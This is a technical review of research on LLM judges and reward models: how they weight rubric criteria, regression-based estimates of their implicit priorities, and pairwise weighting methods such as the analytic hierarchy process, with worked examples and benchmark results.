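A reward model is a judge whose scores train another model. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to follow whatever grading principle is in its prompt. They then varied the priority between accuracy and length on a benchmark that pairs short correct answers with detailed wrong ones. The model picked the correct answer 82.5% of the time when accuracy was the only criterion, and 81.6% when length was to break ties between equally correct answers.

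The model did notably worse when the principle gave accuracy and length equal importance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the unclear priority, but the model may just have been following the principle. If the two qualities count equally, a short correct answer and a long wrong one deserve the same score, so the principle gave no reason to favor the correct one.

They also found that merely listing accuracy and detail as goals sometimes worked worse than the vague principle that good responses are preferred. The best results came from a principle that also set an order of priority, without numbers, by stating how to resolve conflicts. One of its rules was that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one.

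Written reasoning also helped on a separate benchmark with 50 principles, where the model's accuracy was 81.9% with reasoning and 73.9% without. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, against 64.3% for its much smaller version, GPT-4.1 Nano. GPT-4.1 had an advantage, though, because it was one of the four models whose consensus determined the correct rankings. Most of the principles concern a single quality, such as an encouraging tone, so a high score is weak evidence that a model handles trade-offs well.

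### Switching from one criterion to another

The most extreme change of weights moves all the weight from one criterion to another. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 judges by having them compare pairs of answers to questions about images, using one criterion at a time. For most pairs, different criteria favored different answers. The best judge matched the human labels on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended questions and 53.2% of the reasoning problems.

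These figures are less bad than they look, because an open-ended question had 3.3 criteria on average. A judge that was right 72% of the time on each criterion would get them all right about a third of the time. Some errors may also come from misjudging the right criterion rather than attending to the wrong one. BioRubric largely avoids this problem because it is easy to see which biography mentions management.

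Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the answers being judged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so the verdict should be "not met" both times.

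### Numbers in the prompt

Weights are usually numbers, and judges don't always treat a number as the prompt defines it. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed grading scales, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade, and then converted the scores back. A judge that followed the definitions would give the same grades as on the original scale. To allow for random variation, they also ran the original scale twice.

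Kim and colleagues tested whether judges give the same scores when the scale is reversed, so that 5 means worst. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time with the scale unchanged, but only 80.8% of the time with it reversed. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 lost more agreement than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks. The study did not test weights, but a judge swayed by the digit attached to a rating could plausibly misread a weight too.

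### The size of a weight

A swap shows whether the judge treats the right criterion as more important, but not whether it gives that criterion the right amount of extra weight. In a longer rubric, that amount can decide the winner. Suppose three criteria have weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. If answer A meets only the first and answer B meets only the other two, B should win by 60 to 40. With weights of 60%, 25% and 15%, the criteria have the same order of importance, but A should win by 60 to 40.

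A judge that reads the percentages only as a ranking will give the same verdict both times and get one of them wrong. BioRubric can't detect this, because only two facts compete in each family. Cao and colleagues ran regressions on judges' verdicts and found that naming criteria in a prompt does not give direct control over the weights implied by those verdicts. Pairs like this one would show whether stating the percentages gives that control.

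## What judges' verdicts reveal about the weights they apply

The swapped-weights test only works on prompts that include weights, and most don't. Without them, the judge applies its own priorities, which researchers can estimate if the judge gives both a score on each criterion and an overall verdict.

### Estimating weights by regression

Suppose a judge compares pairs of answers on a scale from −2 (B is much better) to +2 (A is much better). It scores each pair for correctness, for style and overall:

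| Pair | Correctness | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | −1 |

Every overall verdict equals the correctness score plus half the style score, so the judge behaves as if correctness counted twice as much as style. Real verdicts never fit this neatly. A regression therefore looks for the weights that come closest:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β_k f_k + error

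Each f is the score on one criterion, each β is the estimated weight of that criterion, and β₀ is a constant. The regression finds the values of β that minimize the total squared error. R² is the share of the variance in the overall verdicts that the weighted scores account for, and the rest is unexplained variance.

Weights estimated from verdicts describe a judge's behavior, not the computation behind it. One judge might always pick the more correct answer and use style only to break ties. Another might give 3 points to the more correct answer and 1 point to the one with better style, then pick the higher total. If an answer can only be better, equal or worse on each criterion, the two judges always give the same verdict, so no regression can tell them apart. If all nine combinations of correctness and style are equally common, a linear regression gives correctness three times the weight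 of style for both judges. It also leaves 17% of the variance in verdicts unexplained, even though neither judge chooses at random. This happens because a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie" does not record the size of the lead.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the judge weighed the criteria. It could form a general impression of an answer and then assign criterion scores to match. A poor fit, meanwhile, can result from how the grades were recorded. When Rao and Callison-Burch fitted weights to the chemistry grades, R² was only 0.54 on one question, mainly because 13 students had received full marks for a correct response while all their criteria were marked false.

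The weights a judge reports might not match its choices, though asking for them is simpler than estimating them by regression. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a study of how well language models can describe their own decisions, has models make choices such as which of two condos to buy and report the weights they used. It then checks the reported weights against regression estimates from those choices.

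### What five criteria leave unexplained

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied regression to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Their prompt defined five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge had to compare the two answers on each criterion, with a short justification, and could not consider anything else. Before giving an overall verdict, the judge had to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain", but the prompt did not specify the weights.

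Feuer and colleagues fitted the weighted sum above and a more flexible formula that includes squares and products of the scores. The flexible formula can represent, for example, a judge whose verdicts depend on style only when an answer is correct.

| Judge | Unexplained by weighted sum | Unexplained by flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.2% | 44.6% |
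| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 62.4–63.1% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 89.9–93.2% | 87.4–90.5% |

The flexible formula improved the fit by less than four percentage points for every judge, so simple interactions between criteria explain little of the gap. The fit was better for both open models when they explained their decisions. Written reasoning similarly helped judges follow rules in the controlled tests.

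Feuer and colleagues call the fit "schematic adherence" and read a low value as a failure to follow the rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the measure, describes a low value as a deviation that no weighting of the criteria can capture. That claim is too strong, because the regression covers only weightings that stay the same for every question. The prompt asked for weights suited to each task, so a judge that followed it perfectly would have received a lower adherence score.

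### Could changing weights explain the gap?

We can estimate how much variance changing weights could leave unexplained. Take an extreme judge that puts all the weight on a single criterion for each question, and uses each of the five criteria equally often. If the criterion scores have equal spread and every pair has correlation r, the best fixed weights are one fifth each, and

R² = (1 + 4r)/5

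When the criteria are uncorrelated, R² is 0.20, so 80% of the variance is unexplained even if the judge has no randomness. The unexplained share falls to 40% at r = 0.5. It is under 6% at r = 0.93, because the criteria then nearly always favor the same answer and it hardly matters which criterion the judge uses.

Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 for most criteria. If the scores on individual answers are that closely related, changing weights can't explain even GPT-4o-mini's 26%. If the correlations are between models' average scores, the individual scores may be much less closely related, and changing weights could easily produce 26%, but not 90%. Feuer and colleagues also define a regression with separate weights for each cluster of similar questions. Results from it would help settle the matter, but they report none.

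Noise is the more likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If a judge's verdict varies from run to run, no set of weights can predict the variation, and all of it lowers the judge's measured adherence. Some of the noise arose because the software recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a score from the output. This happened in 0.06% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but in 13% to 21% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. If the overall verdicts were still readable in those cases, the lost scores would lower R² by roughly the same proportion, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

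The fit to the benchmark's final rankings is also consistent with noise. A weighted sum of the five criteria left only 0.2% unexplained there, and random errors largely cancel when a benchmark averages over many questions. But each set had only 10 or 12 models, and a formula with five weights can fit so few points closely even if it describes the judge poorly.

The order of the answers can also affect verdicts systematically. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four families of open models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers changed places. A judge that guessed each time would reverse only half. In a regression, a preference for the first answer lowers the fit if it affects only the overall verdict, but raises the fit if it also affects the criterion scores, which makes the judge appear to follow its criteria more closely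 than it does.

The high correlations between criteria also have two possible causes. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but a judge's general impression can also spill over into every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this effect for 12 judges on 977 student essays in Portuguese, each scored on five competencies. It looked for correlations between scores that remained after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Scores given in one response shared a common impression, and asking about each criterion in a separate request halved the effect. However, when judges and people used the same scoring scheme, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

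Weights can affect the overall score more when a judge scores each criterion in a separate request, because the scores on different criteria can then differ more. When Feuer and colleagues also used separate requests, the models' scores changed dramatically, but their ranking stayed largely the same.

### The same qualities, different winners

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues used the separate-request approach on a much larger scale. Their 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge checked every pair on 87 attributes, one per request, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million requests. The judges also chose an overall winner for each pair.

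In one pair, the user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Response A explains that it has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. Response B promises to remind the user. All 21 judges found B more direct, and the 17 with a consistent view on openness about limitations found A more open. Yet 10 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. Seven people also all agreed on both attributes but split 3 to 4 on which response they preferred.

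Cao and colleagues found that when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. They call this pattern "hidden consensus". These averages cover 19 judges and exclude the two smallest models, which picked the second answer about 80% of the time in attribute comparisons. Including those models lowers the 85.9% figure to 83.6%.

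The 85.9% covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges disagreed about the winner, 22% of comparisons passed this filter. With a single reading of each attribute and no filter for order, agreement was 69.5%. Cao and colleagues also compared attributes with overall choices on the same pairs of answers, using single readings for both. Judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall choices, so the greater consensus about attributes appears only among the comparisons that judges make reliably.

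Agreement also varied by attribute, which the average doesn't show. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 96.2% of the time about which answer was wordier, but only 66.4% of the time about which final answer was more correct and 64.3% about factual accuracy. Wordiness passed the filter more than four times as often as correctness, so it counts for more in the average. Agreement averaged 76.8% for the quarter of attributes that most influenced overall choices, compared with 87.1% for the quarter that influenced them least. Some disagreements that look like differences in priorities must therefore be disagreements about which answer is right.

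Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had at least 20 reliable comparisons in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one comparison. The remaining disagreement could come from different priorities, attributes that failed the filter, the size of the differences, or noise. Each judge made its overall choice only once and in one order, so the data can't separate these causes for individual pairs.

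### Each judge's priorities

The fitted weights give better evidence that priorities differ. For a choice between two answers, Cao and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a probability:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is 1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B does, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability, and b is a constant. A weight is negative if judges tend to reject answers with more of that attribute, as with harmfulness.

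For Gemma-4-31B, the weight was 0.52 for following instructions and 0.33 for a correct final answer. If A follows the instructions better, B is more correct and they are otherwise equal, the total without b is 0.19, and the formula gives A a 55% chance of winning. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight was on formatting.

These estimates could differ by chance even if all the judges had the same priorities. Cao and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they divided the data in half and fitted each judge's weights on each half separately. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the correlation between a judge's two sets of weights was between 0.911 and 0.986 for every judge, while the average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. Second, they simulated verdicts from judges with identical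 true weights, and the weights fitted to those verdicts had an average correlation of 0.944. So the judges' priorities do differ, even though individual verdicts may be noisy.

The differences also remain when every judge's choices are fitted to the same attribute comparisons, taken from the majority of judges, with an average correlation between judges of 0.575. But individual weights can change a lot. On a scale where a judge's average weight has size 1, the weight of harmfulness averages −5.71 with each judge's own comparisons and −2.54 with the majority's. A weight of 0.33 for correctness therefore depends on the comparisons used to fit it and is not a setting inside the model. Many of the 87 attributes, such as depth, detail and elaboration, also overlap, so the regression can divide the weight between them in several ways without changing its predictions much.

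This overlap may explain why different weights often lead to the same winner. On average, each judge's fitted formula reproduced 82.2% of its choices. That figure fell to 79.9% when Cao and colleagues replaced the judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, and to 73.9% when they instead replaced its attribute comparisons. The two replacements differ in size, so the drops don't show whether weights or comparisons matter more.

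### Weights fitted to labels

So far the weights have described the judges' own choices. Cao and colleagues also fitted weights to the datasets' reference labels, separately for each dataset, without changing the judges' attribute comparisons. As reported earlier, this raised average accuracy on new pairs from 66.48% to 71.97%, or by 3.99 points without RM-Bench. All 21 judges improved on average, but the gain varied greatly between datasets:

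| Dataset | Judges' own choices | Fitted weights | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.05% | 94.44% | +29.37 |
| MT-Bench (human labels) | 62.06% | 78.54% | +16.50 |
| Nectar | 64.47% | 75.09% | +10.62 |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.11% | 71.22% | +0.11 |
| RewardBench | 87.49% | 87.32% | −0.18 |
| JudgeBench | 73.22% | 70.86% | −2.35 |

Cao and colleagues used only the RM-Bench pairs in which the better answer is plain and the worse one is elaborately formatted. The longer answer is the better one in less than 4% of these pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would be about 96% accurate. Weights against length and formatting can therefore make a judge nearly as accurate without improving its judgment of content.

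On JudgeBench, fitted weights hurt several of the best judges. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The dataset includes pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and a judge that can work out the solution gains little from a formula that also includes warmth and vividness. There were also only 463 training labels for 87 weights, well below the minimum of 1,305 under Dawes's rule of thumb.

Asking about each attribute separately may also account for some of the average gain, since the fitted formula uses 174 requests for each pair (87 attributes in two orders), while the judge's own choice uses one. Cao and colleagues also counted an unreadable verdict as an error. On summaries, Qwen3.5-4B started at 33.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many of its verdicts were unreadable or systematically wrong. The fitted weights brought it to 61.1%, partly by bypassing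 those verdicts. The study does not include an equal-weight sum of the same comparisons, with the sign reversed for faults such as harmfulness, which would have shown how much the weights themselves contributed.

Fitted weights also reproduce the preferences in the labels. Choosing the wordier answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, which come from an AI system, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, a set of benchmark questions. Weights learned from one would mislead a judge on the other. Correctness is more dependable, since choosing the answer that judges found more correct beat guessing in all 17 datasets.

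### Fine-tuning and criteria in the prompt

A developer with labels could also use them to fine-tune the judge, which changes its parameters so that its choices match the labels, or to find out which attributes matter most and name them in the prompt. Cao and colleagues compared these methods on four judges. For the prompt, they selected the six attributes with the largest fitted weights for each judge and dataset and turned them into written criteria. They then fitted new weights to the same six attributes.

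| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own choice | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Six criteria in the prompt | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Fitted weights, six attributes | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Fitted weights, 87 attributes | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| Fitted weights, 87 attributes, 256 labels | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
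| Fine-tuning, 256 labels | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |

With all the training labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset, fine-tuning beat fitted weights by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the three Qwen judges. Fine-tuning can change how a judge interprets an answer and vary the judge's priorities by question, while the formula uses one set of weights for a whole dataset. With 256 labels per dataset, fitted weights beat fine-tuning on all four judges. With 32, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-4-Scout did slightly worse with fitted weights than with no adaptation. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

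Adding the other 81 attributes to the best six raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. Once the important attributes are known, a developer could get most of the benefit with 12 requests per pair instead of 174.

Naming the six criteria in the prompt improved every judge, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fitted weights on the same criteria did better than the prompt on three judges, by 1.8 to 2.8 points. On Qwen3.5-27B the two methods effectively tied, with the prompt ahead by 0.07 points. The prompt needed far fewer requests than the fitted weights.

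Cao and colleagues do not print the prompt, and their description of how they built it mentions no percentages, tiers or order of importance. The comparison therefore appears to be between fitted weights and unstated ones, and is not a direct test of in-prompt weights. A prompt that also gave the judge the fitted weights might have eliminated the gap.

Naming criteria in a prompt without weighting them can move a judge's priorities closer to those implied by the labels or further away. Cao and colleagues ran regressions on the judges' new verdicts and measured how closely the implied weights matched those fitted to the labels, on a scale where 100 means identical proportions. The prompt raised this figure from 51 to 72 for Qwen3.5-27B but lowered it from 59 to 54 for Qwen3.5-4B, even though the smaller judge became more accurate. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons also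 became worse at predicting the overall choice. The prompt may have changed how the judges read the answers as well as how they weighted the attributes. Testing this would require repeating the attribute comparisons with the new criteria in the prompt.

A judge's existing priorities can persist even when the prompt names a specific criterion. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), Qwen3 judges of various sizes chose between two answers according to a stated preference. They were consistently less accurate when that preference went against the crowd's usual choice.

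## Comparisons in which only the weights change

The method with fitted weights described above also used dozens of extra requests per answer, so some of its benefit may not have come from the weighting. A more controlled experiment collects the judge's verdicts once and adds them up under several sets of weights. Because the criteria and verdicts stay the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the weights.

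All the studies below use external weighting, so their results are evidence about whether weights help, but not about whether a judge would apply the same weights if they were in its prompt.

Most of these studies measure preference accuracy and give half credit for a tie. Equal weights produce many ties because the score depends only on how many criteria an answer meets, so two answers that each meet three out of five always tie. Unequal weights break most of those ties, which raises accuracy if they favor the preferred answer more than half the time. Some of the gain over equal weights may therefore come from breaking ties rather than from correcting pairs that equal weights ranked in the wrong order.

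### Ways of obtaining weights

The simplest method is to ask a language model to give every criterion a numerical weight in a single request. The model has to consider the whole rubric at once, and language models are inconsistent at expressing judgments as numbers. An early rating can also pull later ones towards it. One remedy is to repeat the request several times and average the results, as the research-report benchmark did. Another is to ask for coarse levels, such as "essential" or "optional", and have a program convert them to fixed numbers. Coarse levels lose detail but leave less room for arbitrary differences.

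A quite different approach ignores importance and looks for overlap. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, collect verdicts on sample answers and measure how the criteria vary together. They then lower the weights of criteria that tend to be met by the same answers. If Σ is the table of covariances between the criteria, the weights are

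w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) × (1, 1, …, 1)

They call these "whitened uniform" weights. The calculation needs no human labels.

In the earlier example about longer working hours, three of the five criteria (a recommendation, a clear position and a definite conclusion) were nearly the same. Suppose those three have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the other two are independent, and all five vary equally. Each of the three then gets 1/√2.8, or 0.60, times the weight of an independent criterion. Their combined share of the total weight falls from 60% to 47%, which is enough to put the more informative answer first.

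However, the correction is only partial. Even m exact copies of a criterion together count √m times as much as a single criterion, so three copies of a minor criterion would still outweigh one essential criterion that has no copies.

The remaining approach is to compare the importance of criteria two at a time, which may be easier for a model than giving each criterion a number. MAPLE collects these comparisons from several models and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, which gives each criterion a strength that predicts how often it wins. Other systems use the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (2024), an early attempt to use this method with language models, skipped the comparisons between criteria because models tended to call their importance "almost the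 same". It instead assumed that criteria the model had listed earlier were more important.

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov et al., 2026) returns to pairwise comparisons, with the judge rating how much more important one criterion is than another on Saaty's scale from 1 to 9. On the 620 answer pairs of JudgeBench, a version that also allowed for the judge's uncertainty raised the accuracy of the small model gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 75.4%. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 87.4% without the method and did no better with it. The baseline was a direct overall score, not equal weights on the same criteria, so the gain may come from using criteria at all rather than from weighting them.

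### Pairwise weights, step by step

*Not All Criteria Matter* introduces Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which also uses Saaty's process, but its experiments do hold the verdicts fixed. One model sets the weights, and another judges the answers.

1. *Compare every pair of criteria twice.* The weighting model sees the user's prompt, the full rubric and two highlighted criteria. It replies "first", "second" or "neutral", with a reason of at most 25 words. It never sees the answers under test. A second request shows the two criteria in the opposite order, because models often favor whichever option comes first.
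2. *Fill in a comparison matrix.* If a criterion wins in both orders, it gets a fixed ratio α in its row of the matrix, and the loser gets 1/α. If the replies are neutral or contradict each other, both get 1.
3. *Calculate the weights.* The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the one set of positive proportions that stays the same when the matrix multiplies it. To find it, a program can start with equal weights, multiply by the matrix, rescale the result to a total of 1, and repeat until the weights settle. A criterion gains more from beating an important criterion than from beating a trivial one.
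4. *Check for contradictions.* A consistency ratio measures how badly the comparisons conflict with one another.
5. *Revise if necessary.* If the ratio exceeds a threshold τ, the model compares every pair again, this time with all its earlier replies and reasons in view. The new matrix replaces the old one only if it is more consistent. The experiments allowed one such round.

The weights depend only on the prompt and the rubric, so the same set can be used for every answer to that prompt. Computing them still takes K(K − 1) requests for a rubric of K criteria, which is 12 for four criteria, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. A revision round doubles the number of requests. With GPT-4.1 as the weighting model, the average input per prompt ranged from about 40,000 to 186,000 tokens across benchmarks.

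### A matrix with four criteria

Suppose α is 3 and the model compares the criteria in the rubric for the question about the capital of France. It judges correctness more important than each of the other three criteria, a source more important than a heading or a friendly closing, and the last two equally important.

| | Correct | Source | Heading | Closing | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
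| Correct | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.487 |
| Source | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.276 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.118 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.118 |

With equal starting weights, the first multiplication gives the row sums 10, 7.33, 2.67 and 2.67, which become 0.441, 0.324, 0.118 and 0.118 after rescaling. A few more rounds produce the final column.

Once the weights have settled, each further multiplication enlarges them by the same factor, the principal eigenvalue λ. With K criteria, λ is exactly K if the comparisons fit together perfectly, and larger otherwise. Here it is 4.154. The consistency index and the consistency ratio are

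CI = (λ − K)/(K − 1) = 0.154/3 = 0.051

CR = CI/RI = 0.051/0.90 = 0.057

RI is the average index of random matrices of the same size, about 0.90 for four criteria. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) states the usual rule that the ratio should not exceed 0.1. He et al. allow up to 0.15.

Suppose the model had wrongly judged the heading more important than correctness in one comparison. Correctness would then rank above the source, the source above the heading, and the heading above correctness. The consistency ratio would rise to 0.45, and the weights would become 0.31 for correctness, 0.30 for the source, 0.27 for the heading and 0.11 for the closing. The revision round is meant to catch this sort of error. It can't catch a model that consistently overrates headings, because those comparisons don't contradict each other.

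The check can also flag a valid ranking. If the model ranks the four criteria in a strict order, with no ties, the consistency ratio is 0.11, just over the usual limit. This happens because the matrix records every preference as 3. If the first criterion counts three times as much as the second, and the second three times as much as the third, the first should count nine times as much as the third, rather than 3. *Not All Criteria Matter* acknowledges this and includes a proof that the weights still come out in the right order. A rule that accepts only more consistent matrices also favors neutral replies, since a model that answered "neutral" to everything would have perfect consistency and equal weights.

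There is a further limit that bears on the earlier theory. In the example, a correct answer with no extras scores 0.487, and a wrong answer with a heading and a closing scores 0.236. But a wrong answer that also cites a source scores 0.513 and wins. The top row of the matrix explains why. For a criterion that beats all the others, the eigenvector equation gives

w = α/(λ − 1 + α), which is at most α/(K − 1 + α)

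With α at 3, the most important of four criteria can have at most half of the total weight, and the most important of ten can have at most a quarter. It would have a majority in a rubric of ten only if α were greater than 9. The method can give correctness more weight than a heading, but with a moderate ratio it can't make correctness decisive, which would still require a gate.

### Results on six benchmarks

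The experiments used six sets of answer pairs. RubricBench has difficult pairs with expert-written rubrics, and ResearchQA has scholarly questions with rubrics based on survey articles. The other four used AI-written rubrics: JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness; the chat part of RM-Bench; RewardBench's Chat-Hard; and RewardBench 2's Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions. GPT-4.1 set the weights, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the pairs.

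The paper's headline improvement of up to 5.79% is relative to the accuracy with equal weights, and equals 4.2 percentage points in absolute terms. The first row of this table gives the accuracy with equal weights, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Source of the weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench Chat | Chat-Hard | Precise-IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
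| Equal weights | 77.1% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| Numbers in one request | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Numbers in one request (AdaRubric) | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Average of repeated requests | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.5 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| Coarse levels (Rubrics as Rewards) | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
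| Coarse levels (Chasing the Tail) | +1.1 | +2.1 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Lower weights for correlated criteria | +0.9 | +2.7 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Pairwise comparisons (MAPLE) | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Pairwise comparisons with revision | +2.4 | +2.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +4.2 | +2.6 |

Pairwise comparisons with revision did best on every benchmark, with gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. Plain numbers from one request, which many systems use, had little benefit, with results ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.8. Coarse levels are no harder to obtain and gained about 1.5 points on average.

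The published fractions are consistent with test sets of 169 to 1,147 pairs, 3,259 in total. If those sizes are right, the best method gained about 82 pairs overall, but only 5 on ResearchQA and 6 on Chat-Hard. Its lead over the best rival was half a pair on ResearchQA and one pair on Chat-Hard, counting a tie as half. The table is much stronger evidence that reasonable weights beat equal ones than it is for the exact order of the methods.

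Part of the benefit may also come from the comparison prompt's advice to rank criteria tied to explicit requirements above those about general quality, and specific, unique requirements above duplicates. These priorities are sensible and particularly suit a benchmark about exact instructions. In one variant, the weighting model compared all the pairs in a single request for each display order. This variant kept 3.5 of the 4.2 points gained on Precise-IF, so separate requests contributed little there. They mattered more elsewhere, since the variant gained only 0.9 points on average across the six benchmarks.

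### Settings chosen for each benchmark

The researchers chose the ratio α and the threshold τ separately for each benchmark and do not mention using held-out data to do so. If they chose the settings that gave the best results on the same labeled pairs used to measure accuracy, the reported accuracy is too high. Accuracy with equal weights would not be inflated in this way, because equal weights have no settings to choose.

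Three other results suggest how serious this is. First, accuracy hardly changed once α reached 2. This fits the earlier calculation, in which most of the benefit of weighting an essential criterion came from the first doubling. The method also beat correlation-based weights, on average over four of the benchmarks, at every tested ratio from 2 upwards, so the choice of α probably made little difference.

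The threshold may have mattered more. Without the revision round there is no threshold to choose, and the average gain over equal weights falls from 2.6 to 1.9 points. That gain is only 0.2 points larger than the gain from correlation-based weights, which need no comparisons of importance.

Finally, the researchers repeated the test with verdicts from four other judges. Accuracy rose in 23 of 24 comparisons and fell by 0.3 points in the other. The average gain was about 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the main judge. On RubricBench the gain was 0.4 to 1.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the main judge, as we would expect if the settings were overfitted to that judge. But all four judges gained more than the main one on Chat-Hard, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Overall, these weights seem to raise accuracy by roughly two points over equal ones.

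The choice of judge can matter far more than the choice of weights. With equal weights on JudgeBench, accuracy was 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and 80.2% with Gemini-3.5-Flash's. No set of weights in the study produced a gain close to that difference. The choice of weighting model mattered much less. All five models tested beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, and even weights from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini added 1.5 to 3.0 points.

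The researchers removed any weights that came with the rubrics so that every method started from the same criteria, but they don't report how the original weights would have performed, which would have been a useful baseline. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* points out that designers of professional exams derive their weights directly from expert judgment. A test against expert weights would show whether a language model's comparisons can replace that judgment. The researchers suspect that in medicine a model may not know enough to judge which criteria matter.

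### Correlated criteria and tree-shaped rubrics

Shen and colleagues had already compared equal, model-assigned and correlation-based weights in February 2026, on rubrics that their own system had written and refined.

| Judge and test set | Equal weights | Numbers from a model | Correlation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
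| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

Correlation-based weights scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher than equal weights. PPE contains about 10,200 human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena, so a gain of 2.5 points there is about 250 pairs, far too many to attribute to chance. Weights set by the model itself also helped in this study, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

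Better criteria helped much more than better weights. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right 42.9% of the time with a rubric that a model had written from the question alone, 66.8% when the model had also seen sample answers, and 70.0% with the refined rubric and equal weights. Replacing the equal weights with the best weights added another 3.3 points.

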